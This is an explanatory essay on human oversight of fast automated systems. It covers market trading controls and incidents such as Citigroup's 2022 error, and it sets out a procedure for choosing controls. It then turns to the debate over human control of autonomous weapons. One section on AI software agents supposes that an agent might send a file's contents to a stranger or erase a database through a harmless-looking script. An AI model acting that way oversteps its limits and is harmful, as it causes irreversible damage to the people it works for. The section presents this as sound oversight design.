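Golub and colleagues blame the rules of the US stock market, where the same share trades on many exchanges at once. The rules forbid an exchange from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. To trade quickly, a broker can use an *intermarket sweep order*, which takes the best price on every exchange and then goes through all the remaining offers on one of them.

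Suppose someone wants to sell 1,000 shares, and exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 at $100. Exchange B has buyers for another 5,000 at $99.99, but the next buyers on A offer $99.50, $99 and $98.50. With a sweep order, the seller can sell 100 shares on B and send the other 900 to A, where the price falls to $98.50. Buyers on B would have taken those 900 shares at $99.99.

Golub and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs's share price fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds in October 2008 and then immediately recovered. Sweep orders produced 57 of the 58 trades in the fall.

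They attribute 68% of the jumps in their sample to sweep orders. In another 5%, an exchange automatically forwarded part of an order to its competitors and then filled the rest at worse prices. They could not classify the remaining 28%. Sweep orders accounted for 87% of all trades during the jumps, while a study they cite put them at 32% of trading volume in the Flash Crash, so sweep orders seem unusually common in these jumps.

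Johnson and colleagues had argued that regulation was not the cause, because rises were about as frequent as falls. That is reasonable for a rule that affects only falling prices, such as a restriction on short selling. But the rule that Golub and colleagues blame applies to both buying and selling, so it should produce jumps in both directions.

The two explanations are also easier to reconcile than either group suggests. Somebody has to choose to send a sweep order, and Golub and colleagues themselves think high-frequency traders are the likely source, because the jumps are so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. Machines may therefore start many of the jumps, while the rules let each one go further than it otherwise would.

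### Gaps in the order book

More recently, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, examined 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 in both groups, and compared them with earlier results for 2007 and 2008. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase is weak evidence of a rising trend, because 492 of the 2021 jumps happened on one day, 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares during a wave of speculative buying.

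Henrichs and colleagues think that the main cause is a brief shortage of orders. Traders cancel some of their waiting orders, which leaves gaps between the prices that remain. The next order to buy or sell then has to jump across a gap. Three findings support this:

- The difference between the best buying and selling prices widened before the jumps began.
- The largest price changes tended to come with small amounts of trading.
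- Most jumps happened just after regular trading opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when there are often fewer waiting orders.

On this account it does not matter whether people or machines do the trading, since either can cancel an order. Henrichs and colleagues go further and conclude that interactions between high-frequency traders do not appear to be responsible. Their data cannot establish this, because the trade and quote records do not identify the traders. The researchers do accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

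Studies that separate types of trader have mixed results. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, studied similar jumps in the shares of 350 large British companies from January 2014 to June 2015. On average, firms that mainly trade on behalf of clients appeared to drive the price, though some of them use technology like that of high-frequency traders. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders start the jumps, but found that these traders make the jumps worse by trading in the same direction. Desagre and colleagues also warn that the answer depends on how researchers define a jump.

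Regulators who want fewer jumps need to settle this dispute. Golub and colleagues suggest that regulators consider banning sweep orders, but a ban would do little about jumps caused by cancelled orders. A single trading firm can protect itself without knowing the cause by limiting how far from the recent price its software may trade.

A supervisor can still act after a jump is over. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24% of the share price in the minute before a jump to 0.58% in the minute after. Trading therefore stays more expensive than usual for at least a minute, which gives a supervisor time to decide whether the firm's software should keep trading that stock.

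## Emergency shutoffs for automated trading

Supervisors cannot stop most automated trades one by one. Brokers and exchanges therefore rely on preset limits, which people fix beforehand and machines enforce, and on switches that halt a whole program, firm or market. An erroneous order meets them in roughly this sequence:

| Control | What triggers it | Who acts, and how fast | Open orders | Positions |
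|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sending | An order is too big, badly priced or a duplicate | A machine, before the order leaves the firm | The order never reaches the market | No change |
| Message or position limit | Too many messages, or too much money at risk | A machine, once the count passes the limit | The firm sends no more; earlier orders may stay | The firm keeps them |
| Firm's kill switch | A supervisor's decision or a preset condition | A person may take minutes to decide; cancelling is much faster | The firm cancels them | The firm keeps them |
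| Cancellation on disconnection | The exchange loses contact with the firm | A machine, usually within seconds | The exchange cancels most of them | The firm keeps them |
| Exchange's kill switch | A request from the firm, a suspension or a preset limit | A person or a machine | The exchange cancels them and can refuse new ones | The firm keeps them |
| Price band and pause | A share's price reaches a set distance from its recent average | A machine; the band works instantly, the pause after 15 seconds | Most stay, and their owners can cancel them | Owners cannot sell during the pause |
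| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | A machine, as soon as the index reaches the threshold | Most stay, and their owners can cancel them | Owners cannot sell during the halt |

None of these controls closes a position, so after any shutoff somebody has to decide what to do with the shares the firm already holds.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the rule under which the agency later penalised Knight Capital. Its text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls designed to reject orders that

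- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- exceed appropriate limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial checks under its exclusive control, so that customers cannot loosen them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply.

The rule does not set any figures. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes the choice of a dollar limit as a business judgement that the broker should be able to justify. Under this guidance, a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand can rely on manual checks. Once any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks have to be automatic, so a supervisor watching a screen does not satisfy the rule.

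The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, as the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Firms must cap each order's value and number of shares, and block orders priced too far from the market. With a 5% *price collar*, for example, a firm's computer would block an order to buy a $100 share for more than $105. To send a blocked order anyway, the firm needs its risk managers to verify the exception and a designated person to authorise it.

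Checking orders one at a time can miss a large mistake, because trading programs split a big "parent" order into many small "child" orders. If someone types 10 million shares instead of 10,000 and the program sends them 100 at a time, every child order looks normal. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to check both the parent order and the running total of its child orders.

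### Limits on messages and positions

RTS 6 also requires a cap on how many messages a firm sends to an exchange, and a *throttle* on how often a program repeats a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If nobody responds, the program therefore stays off instead of continuing to trade.

An incident at Citigroup's London broker in May 2021 shows why a firm needs to know that such limits are switched on. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the firm was sending about 600 orders per second for a single share when the exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT staff asked the trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by 14:45, by which time the program had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At a steady 600 per second, that many orders would take about half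 an hour, so the fault had probably begun about ten minutes before the exchange noticed. At the same rate, a cap of 10,000 orders would have stopped the program after about 17 seconds.

Citigroup had a control against duplicate orders. Four months earlier, staff had asked to remove some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug switched off the duplicate control as well. The firm's risk staff saw nothing wrong, because a disabled control sends no alerts and so looked the same on their screens as a working one that had found no duplicates.

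RTS 6 requires firms to test their systems every year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. That is a sensible minimum for a busy market, but a runaway program can generate far more than twice a firm's normal traffic.

A position limit counts what the firm has bought or sold, not the orders it is sending. It needs an exception for orders that reduce the position. If a firm with a $50 million limit reaches $60 million because several orders fill at once, a limit that blocks all trading would prevent it from selling the excess.

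### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A year later, the same broker made a much larger mistake even though a person approved the order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times almost to the second.

On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40. The order came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 different stocks.

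The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. Because the price feed was down, the system used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of the other option, "Cancel all". Reading every warning at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes. The most important warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

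The hard blocks removed 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

This trader was in the loop, since nothing would have reached the market without a click, and faced no deadline. The veto was only a formality because the screen hid one important fact among hundreds of lesser ones, and because traders had learned to dismiss the pop-up. After an earlier incident in 2020, a trader had told the firm that warnings about price limits appeared frequently. That same year, Citigroup's auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides were appropriate.

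A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the mistake.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

The program began selling at 8:56:40. It was supposed to spread the orders over the whole day, and this slow pace limited the damage, although it was not intended as a safety measure. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the remaining orders, worth $163 billion.

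Within six seconds, the system also produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually handled outside clients, did not escalate the alerts. When European share prices fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause while the alerts about their own firm's orders were on their system. A separate monitoring team saw only a few of the alerts because its software had filtered out most of them. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

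The trader was the first to notice the mistake, at 9:07, when a risk report showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices instead of one of more than $1 billion on rising prices. It took the trader several attempts to cancel the order, which finally stopped at 9:10:30. If the selling ran at a steady pace, about $350 million of the $1.4 billion total was sold in those last three and a half minutes.

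Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The automatic controls still worked far better than the people did. Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the original order, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

### What supervisors asked for in 2025 and 2026

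After the crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms check their orders. They found that most firms had checks, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". The 2026 briefing clarifies that a block does not count as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. It also recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details.

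Retyping the order might not have prevented Citigroup's error, since the trader could have entered 58 million in the wrong field twice. A better prompt would have required the trader to type the total value in dollars and compared that figure with the order.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more positive and found that all ten trading firms had adequate pre-trade checks. Many ran them on an internal server that no order could bypass. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The review relied on the firms' self-assessments, documents and data, and on meetings with staff, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they work during a fault.

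ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically covers artificial intelligence, and applies the existing rules to it. It says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions and, when setting limits, should consider the full range of signals that an AI model might send to a trading program. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change, and says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a model. AI-based trading is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, although the list is reviewed annually.

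A firm that has a person approve each order is still subject to these rules if a computer has set the order's price, timing or size, because ESMA counts that as algorithmic trading.

Hard limits suit AI-based trading because they work even if no one understands the model. A $4 billion cap blocks a $5 billion order whether a neural network or a human trader placed it. These limits are much less effective against a model that makes bad trades of ordinary size, or against many firms whose models all sell at once.

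### The firm's kill switch

RTS 6 requires every firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which program, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to this shutoff or be able to reach someone who does.

A program that is still running can send new orders after its existing ones are cancelled. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut programs down without disrupting the market. It also requires a policy on when to use the kill switch and a plan for managing the positions that remain.

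The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and both the trader in charge and an independent risk manager must be watching. In five seconds, Citigroup's program in 2021 would have sent 3,000 orders, before anyone had started to read the alert. A kill switch that depends on a person can therefore back up the automatic limits but cannot replace them.

A stop can also create risk if it interrupts a *hedge*, a pair of trades in which one offsets the risk of the other. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of index futures when someone presses the switch. The firm now owns the shares without protection, and a 3% fall in their price would cost it $300,000.

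A size limit, rather than a kill switch, caused a similar problem at Citigroup in May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. A client wanted to move its shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase at first, split it in two, and placed an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They noticed the rejected sale too late. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

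The exchange's limit worked as designed on each order, but Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders and showed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency. A kill switch has the same weakness if it treats related orders separately. Designers can reduce the danger by adding a setting that blocks new trades but lets hedges finish, though this may let bad orders through if a faulty program labels them as hedges.

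Fear of a false stop can make supervisors hesitate, and it can also lead staff to loosen automatic limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. During the 2022 mistake, the control suspended only eight orders. A limit loosened during a crisis should return to its old value automatically unless a person renews the change.

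### When the connection drops or the exchange steps in

A firm that loses its connection cannot cancel its orders, and their prices soon become outdated. Many exchanges therefore offer *cancel on disconnect*. The firm's computer sends a regular signal, and if the signal stops, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders. Some orders may remain, such as those on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that the firm has marked to stay open beyond the day.

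A safe response to a lost link is easier to choose for a trading system than for a drone swarm, because a cancelled order needs no further control, while a drone still has to fly somewhere. But cancelling orders can leave a firm with half a hedge, and a network fault that disconnects many firms at once would remove many of the market's buyers and sellers.

The exchange may also have its own kill switch. Under RTS 7, the EU's companion regulation for trading venues, an exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if there are erroneous duplicate orders, or if the exchange or a regulator suspends the member. This protects against a fault that also disables the member's own controls.

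But an exchange sees only its own market. If a broker sets a $10 million limit at each of ten exchanges, a fault could still build up $100 million in total. An exchange that cancels one half of a hedge may also not know that the other half exists. SEC staff let brokers use an exchange's tools to comply with Rule 15c3-5, but expect them to coordinate the limits across exchanges and verify for themselves that the tools work.

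### Price bands and pauses for one share

If an erroneous order gets past all of this, it may still run into limits on the price of the share. US exchanges began to phase in a system called Limit Up–Limit Down in 2013, in response to the Flash Crash. For shares in the S&P 500 and other large companies, trades must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most other shares above $3 and wider for cheaper ones. For a large company's share with an average price of $100, it works like this:

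1. Exchanges allow trades only between $95 and $105.
2. A faulty program sends a huge order to sell. Exchanges fill it down to $95 and no further.
3. If buyers take everything on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading goes on as usual.
4. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies to all US exchanges, and then reopens trading with an auction.

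The price band itself responds as fast as the exchange's computers, so it can prevent absurd prices like those of the Flash Crash, but not the much smaller ultrafast jumps. It also limits only prices, so a runaway program can still trade enormous quantities inside the band.

### Market-wide halts

The last layer stops all US share trading. It depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

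| Fall in the S&P 500 | If the index closed at 5,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Below 4,650 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Below 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | Below 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% threshold halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. That is encouraging, but the group was judging its own industry's system, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

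### When pauses spread

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China, and many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. Trading pauses in individual securities added to the confusion. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, an average of nearly three each.

Most of the pauses were in *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy the fund and sell the shares it holds when the fund is too cheap, and do the reverse when it is too expensive. When some of those shares were paused or had not opened, traders could not work out what the fund was worth or complete the offsetting trades, so many withdrew. With few buyers left, some funds' prices collapsed and hit their own bands,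 which paused those funds too. One fund that holds S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly traded more than 40% below its previous close, although its holdings had fallen far less.

Each pause followed its rule, but the rules treated every security separately, while the traders who kept prices in line depended on many securities at once. Exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen to make repeated pauses less likely. Designers of automatic stops for parts of a larger system should ask which other parts depend on the stopped one.

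### Rushing to sell before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also speed up the fall that the halt is meant to interrupt, because investors who want to sell have a reason to do so before trading stops. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow halted trading for half an hour under the US rules then in force. After the market reopened, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and trading paused for 15 minutes. Within a minute or two of reopening, its total fall reached 7%. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

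Both cases fit the magnet effect, but prices might have kept falling anyway. China's thresholds were also unusually close together, so investors had good reason to think that the first halt was their last chance to sell. The US thresholds of 7% and 13% are further apart.

Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath provided stronger evidence in 2019 by comparing trading pauses on Nasdaq with similar episodes in which trading continued. Pauses tended to break the price trend and helped the market find a new price. But afterwards prices were more volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses therefore seem to help people reassess a price, but they don't necessarily calm the market.

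### Delays of microseconds and auctions every tenth of a second

Some reformers would rather slow trading down all the time. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX updates the prices of certain waiting orders without this delay, so a fast trader who sees a price change elsewhere cannot trade against those orders at the old price.

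The measured effects of such delays depend on their design. In 2015, Canada's TSX Alpha exchange began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds, but it exempted some traders who post prices for others to accept. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that this design helped those traders avoid unfavourable deals and worsened conditions on other exchanges. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found no effect on market-wide trading costs.

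In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more radical change, which was to collect orders and match them all at a single price in an auction held, for example, every tenth of a second. Exchanges now handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so whoever reacts first to public news wins, even by a millionth of a second. With auctions, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than another has an advantage only when the news comes in the last 100 microseconds or so before an auction closes, which is about 0.1% of the time. Otherwise both orders arrive in time, and the traders have to compete on price.

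Budish and colleagues studied brief price differences between an S&P 500 future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Faster technology changed which traders won the race to exploit these differences, but each one remained about as profitable. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found that such races made up about a fifth of trading volume in large British shares. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

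Auctions also have drawbacks. If a trader hedges in two markets and one order fills first, the trader is unprotected until the other fills. An exchange that switches alone may lose business to faster rivals. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Several European exchanges hold very short auctions alongside continuous trading, but this is poor evidence of what would happen if a whole market switched to auctions. Auctions might soften some of the ultrafast price jumps, because a large order would be matched against everyone else's orders from the same tenth of a second. They would not have stopped Knight's program, which would have entered its unwanted orders in every auction.

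### Why minutes help people and microseconds do not

Neither reform gives a supervisor time to judge a trade, though both change which machine wins and may make the market fairer or cheaper. Even pressing a button when an expected signal appears takes a person about 660 times as long as IEX's delay and more than twice as long as the interval between the proposed auctions.

A longer delay would not be enough by itself. It moves every order back by the same amount, so a supervisor still faces just as many orders per second.

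A pause stops trading and gives supervisors time to think. In five minutes, a supervisor can make about ten half-minute judgements. That is too few to review thousands of orders but enough for a few larger questions, such as whether the firm's own program caused the fall, whether its position is what it should be, and whether to switch the program off before trading resumes. Other firms can use the same five minutes to decide that a share has become cheap and place orders to buy it.

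The staff responsible still have to know that the pause concerns them. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to alert staff when one of its programs triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. In 2022, Citigroup's covering desk had almost 14 minutes to act and spent part of that time asking others why the market was falling.

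## Choosing and testing what replaces the individual veto

Brokers and exchanges replaced vetoes of individual trades with layers of limits, blocks and pauses. Designers of other fast systems can borrow these controls, but they have to choose them separately for each kind of action, because a person may have time to veto some of a machine's actions but not others.

### A decision procedure

For each kind of action, the designer needs to know the shortest veto window, the event density at the busiest moments, and whether anyone can undo the action. The choice can then go as follows:

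1. If people can cheaply undo the action, and would notice a mistake while undoing it still helps, let the machine act. Keep a log and test the undo.
2. If nobody can undo it, compare the veto window and the peak event density with the times supervisors need. If nearly all judgements would finish in time, a human on the loop may be enough.
3. If they would not, ask whether the action can wait. If it can, hold it until a person approves it. If there are too many actions to approve, slow the machine down, let software pick out the doubtful cases, or have people approve whole plans.
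4. If the action cannot wait, look for a preset limit that a machine can check and that keeps the worst plausible damage acceptable. Add an automatic stop for faults inside the limit.
5. If no such limit exists, do not automate the action.

Undoing comes first because it gives people much more time. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, its staff have 30 days to notice a wrong deletion, however fast the machine made it.

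A ship's defence against a supersonic missile reaches step 4, because nobody can undo the shot and the ship cannot wait. A drone attack on a parked truck can usually wait for approval, so it stops at step 3. If jamming has cut the drone's link, nobody can approve the attack, and the designer needs a limit that would reliably spare a civilian truck. If nobody can write one, the drone should hold its fire until the link returns.

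### For and against each control

If a machine must get approval before it acts, a late or absent reviewer delays the action instead of letting the harm happen. But requests queue up, and people who get too many approve by habit, as users of AI agents do. An approval can also go out of date before the machine acts on it, so it should expire after a set time.

Preset limits work at machine speed and without a radio link. They are also easy to inspect, because anyone can read a rule that a drone may not leave a certain valley or that a program may not spend more than $50,000. But they don't prevent mistakes inside the limit, and they only cover dangers that somebody foresaw. People also tend to loosen limits that get in the way, as Citigroup's staff did in 2020.

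An automatic stop can react to a fault before a person notices it. The designer has to choose a trigger that does not rely on the part that might fail, such as a separate count of orders sent in a trading system. A more sensitive trigger causes more false stops, which can do more harm than the fault itself in a system such as a missile defence under attack.

Deliberate slowing can mean two different things. A delay before each action lengthens the veto window but leaves just as many actions to judge. A cap on the rate reduces the number of actions, and it also limits the damage before a stop:

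highest safe rate = acceptable damage / (damage per wrong action × time to stop)

Suppose a firm can accept a loss of $10,000, each wrong order costs $50, and staff need two minutes to stop the program. Even if every order is wrong, the firm stays within its limit at about 1.7 orders per second. With an automatic stop that takes two seconds, it could allow 100 per second. A faster stop therefore lets the designer run the machine faster at the same risk. The drawback of limiting speed is that speed is often the reason for automating, and an enemy or competitor may not slow down too. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on limits for autonomous weapons, nevertheless argues that such systems may need to run at human speed.

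Machine screening gives people more time for each doubtful case, but nobody checks the actions the software lets through. A designer can estimate how many errors the software misses by having people review a random sample of those actions. If reviewers check 300 carefully and find no errors, the error rate among the actions that passed is probably below 1%.

Not automating is the right choice when a mistake would be severe, permanent and too fast to catch, and no rule can prevent it. But people also make such mistakes, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did, so a designer who rejects automation should compare it with how well people perform under the same pressure, not with a perfect decision.

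### An example with AI software agents

Suppose an online shop has ten AI agents that maintain its software, and each takes an action every 20 seconds. That makes 1,800 actions an hour. If one engineer needs ten seconds to judge each, an hour of the agents' work takes five hours to check. A cancel button would be useless for most of it. The engineer sorts the actions instead:

| Action | Per hour | Can people undo it? | Control |
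|---|---|---|---|
| Read code or run a test | 1,400 | Little to undo if the agent has no access to secrets | Runs freely on an isolated computer |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | 390 | Yes, from the version history | Runs freely; the engineer reviews the finished change |
| Release a new version to customers | 4 | Partly; the old version can return, but customers may have lost orders | Goes to 1% of customers first; returns to the old version if errors rise |
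| Pay a supplier, e-mail customers or erase records for good | 6 | No | Waits for approval |

The six permanent actions need more thought, but at, say, two minutes each, they take up only 12 minutes of the hour. If they arrive at random, an agent waits two and a half minutes on average for a decision. No action goes ahead until the supervisor decides, so the supervisor's absence delays a payment but does not let a wrong one through.

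The sorting works only if the labels are accurate. An agent that can read files and reach the internet might send a file's contents to a stranger, which nobody can undo, even though reading a file looks harmless. An agent might also run a script called "clean-up" that erases a database. The designer should therefore enforce the rule outside the agent, for example by giving the agent an account that cannot erase records. Unknown commands should wait for approval, though if there are many, the engineer will soon be clicking through requests again.

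A small change can make some permanent actions reversible. If the shop moves records to an archive for 30 days before erasing them, the agents can delete freely. Holding e-mails for ten minutes is a weaker fix, because it only helps if somebody reads them in that time.

Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how many errors the engineer catches. At six actions an hour, the agents request about 12,000 approvals in a working year, which take 400 hours to review. At $100 an hour, that review costs $40,000. If one action in 500 is wrong and each mistake costs $5,000, there are 24 mistakes worth $120,000. An engineer who catches 60% of them saves $72,000, well above the cost of review. At the 13.6% that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, the saving is only about $16,000, and the shop would do better to make the actions reversible or cap the payments.

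### Do limits set beforehand count as human control?

The choice is mostly about cost for software agents, but for weapons there is also a moral and legal dispute about whether people who set limits in advance still control each attack.

The US government's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 American diplomats explained to other governments that this means people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they must control it manually.

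Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who studied how armed forces choose targets, gave this view a practical basis in 2019. In a planned air strike, analysts, lawyers and commanders select the target and the weapon, often days in advance. The pilot who releases a guided bomb may not be able to see the target or judge whether it is lawful. If this counts as human control, Ekelhof argued, the control lies in the whole process, not only in the last decision.

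Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot who helped refine the fan-out formula, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that a person who has to decide under time pressure, with too much information and in fear of attack, is "very far from meaningful human control". In 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots were fully in control but had misidentified the helicopters.

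Cummings would replace last-moment control with certification at two levels. Commanders would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Engineers would then have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. In 2019, Cummings thought that missiles aimed at mapped buildings already met this standard but that weapons using machine learning to recognise moving targets did not, and still wanted people to identify moving targets.

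Two of Cummings's own points show how much this approach assumes. Engineers did not know how to test learning systems for unforeseen errors, so nobody could yet certify the weapons that most need it. And in 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had the wrong location for their intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. The planners had time to think and a review process, and the bomb hit the location they had chosen. Judging in advance allows more time, but a mistake in the plan can be carried out if nobody checks again later.

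The opposing side wants a person to think about each attack. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, set out five levels of control, adapted from scales like Sheridan's. At level four, a program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto the attack. Sharkey considers this unacceptable because it encourages automation bias and leaves no room for doubt. He also rejects level three, where a person must approve the program's choice, because people tend to accept what the machine proposes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

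Sharkey's objection to the short veto fits the evidence on reaction times and complacency well. His objection to approval is harder to apply to every case. A person with half an hour and independent pictures of the target can do more than rubber-stamp a proposal. A person who picks from a machine's list at level two can also be just as biased by that list as someone who approves a machine's proposal.

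The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants both limits and supervision. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the fact that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The law still requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful, so they have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, taking into account foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC says they can do this only under strict constraints.

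The area a drone searches and the time it spends there strongly affect the risk to civilians. Suppose a civilian truck that looks like a target to the drone enters each square kilometre once every 100 hours on average. A drone that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes has about one chance in 600 of meeting such a truck. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours would meet six on average. The commanders of both drones set limits beforehand, but only the first has much reason to believe that every likely strike is lawful. That belief still depends on the traffic estimate, which could be badly wrong if people start to flee.

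The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and could operate only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a summary of its recommendations, some of these limits should enable human judgement "in relation to a specific attack". The ICRC thus treats preset limits as a way to make supervision possible, while the American view allows militaries to rely more on the limits themselves.

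### A graded rule

In their 2019 essay *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to settle the dispute by asking for different levels of human control in different situations. They think human control has to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on protected people, make somebody answerable for violations of the law, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions over life and death.

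They reject a Dutch proposal under which control at the planning stage would be enough. That may work for a known, fixed target, they say, but not for a weapon that circles over an area looking for targets, since conditions may change after launch. They also reject a single strict rule for all weapons, because it would treat a system that shoots down rockets like one that hunts for people in a city. Their default is Sharkey's two highest levels of control, with exceptions that states would agree on:

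| Level | What the person does | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Best | Default |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Acceptable for targets chosen during planning; the minimum for attacks on people where there are no civilians |
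| 4 | Can stop an attack that a program has started | Unacceptable | Possibly acceptable for purely defensive weapons |
| 5 | Nothing after activation | Unacceptable | No exception |

The exceptions would depend on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Swarming, learning and long searches for targets would always be reasons for more human control. A state that wanted an exception might have to tell the other states which weapon it was for and why that weapon qualified.

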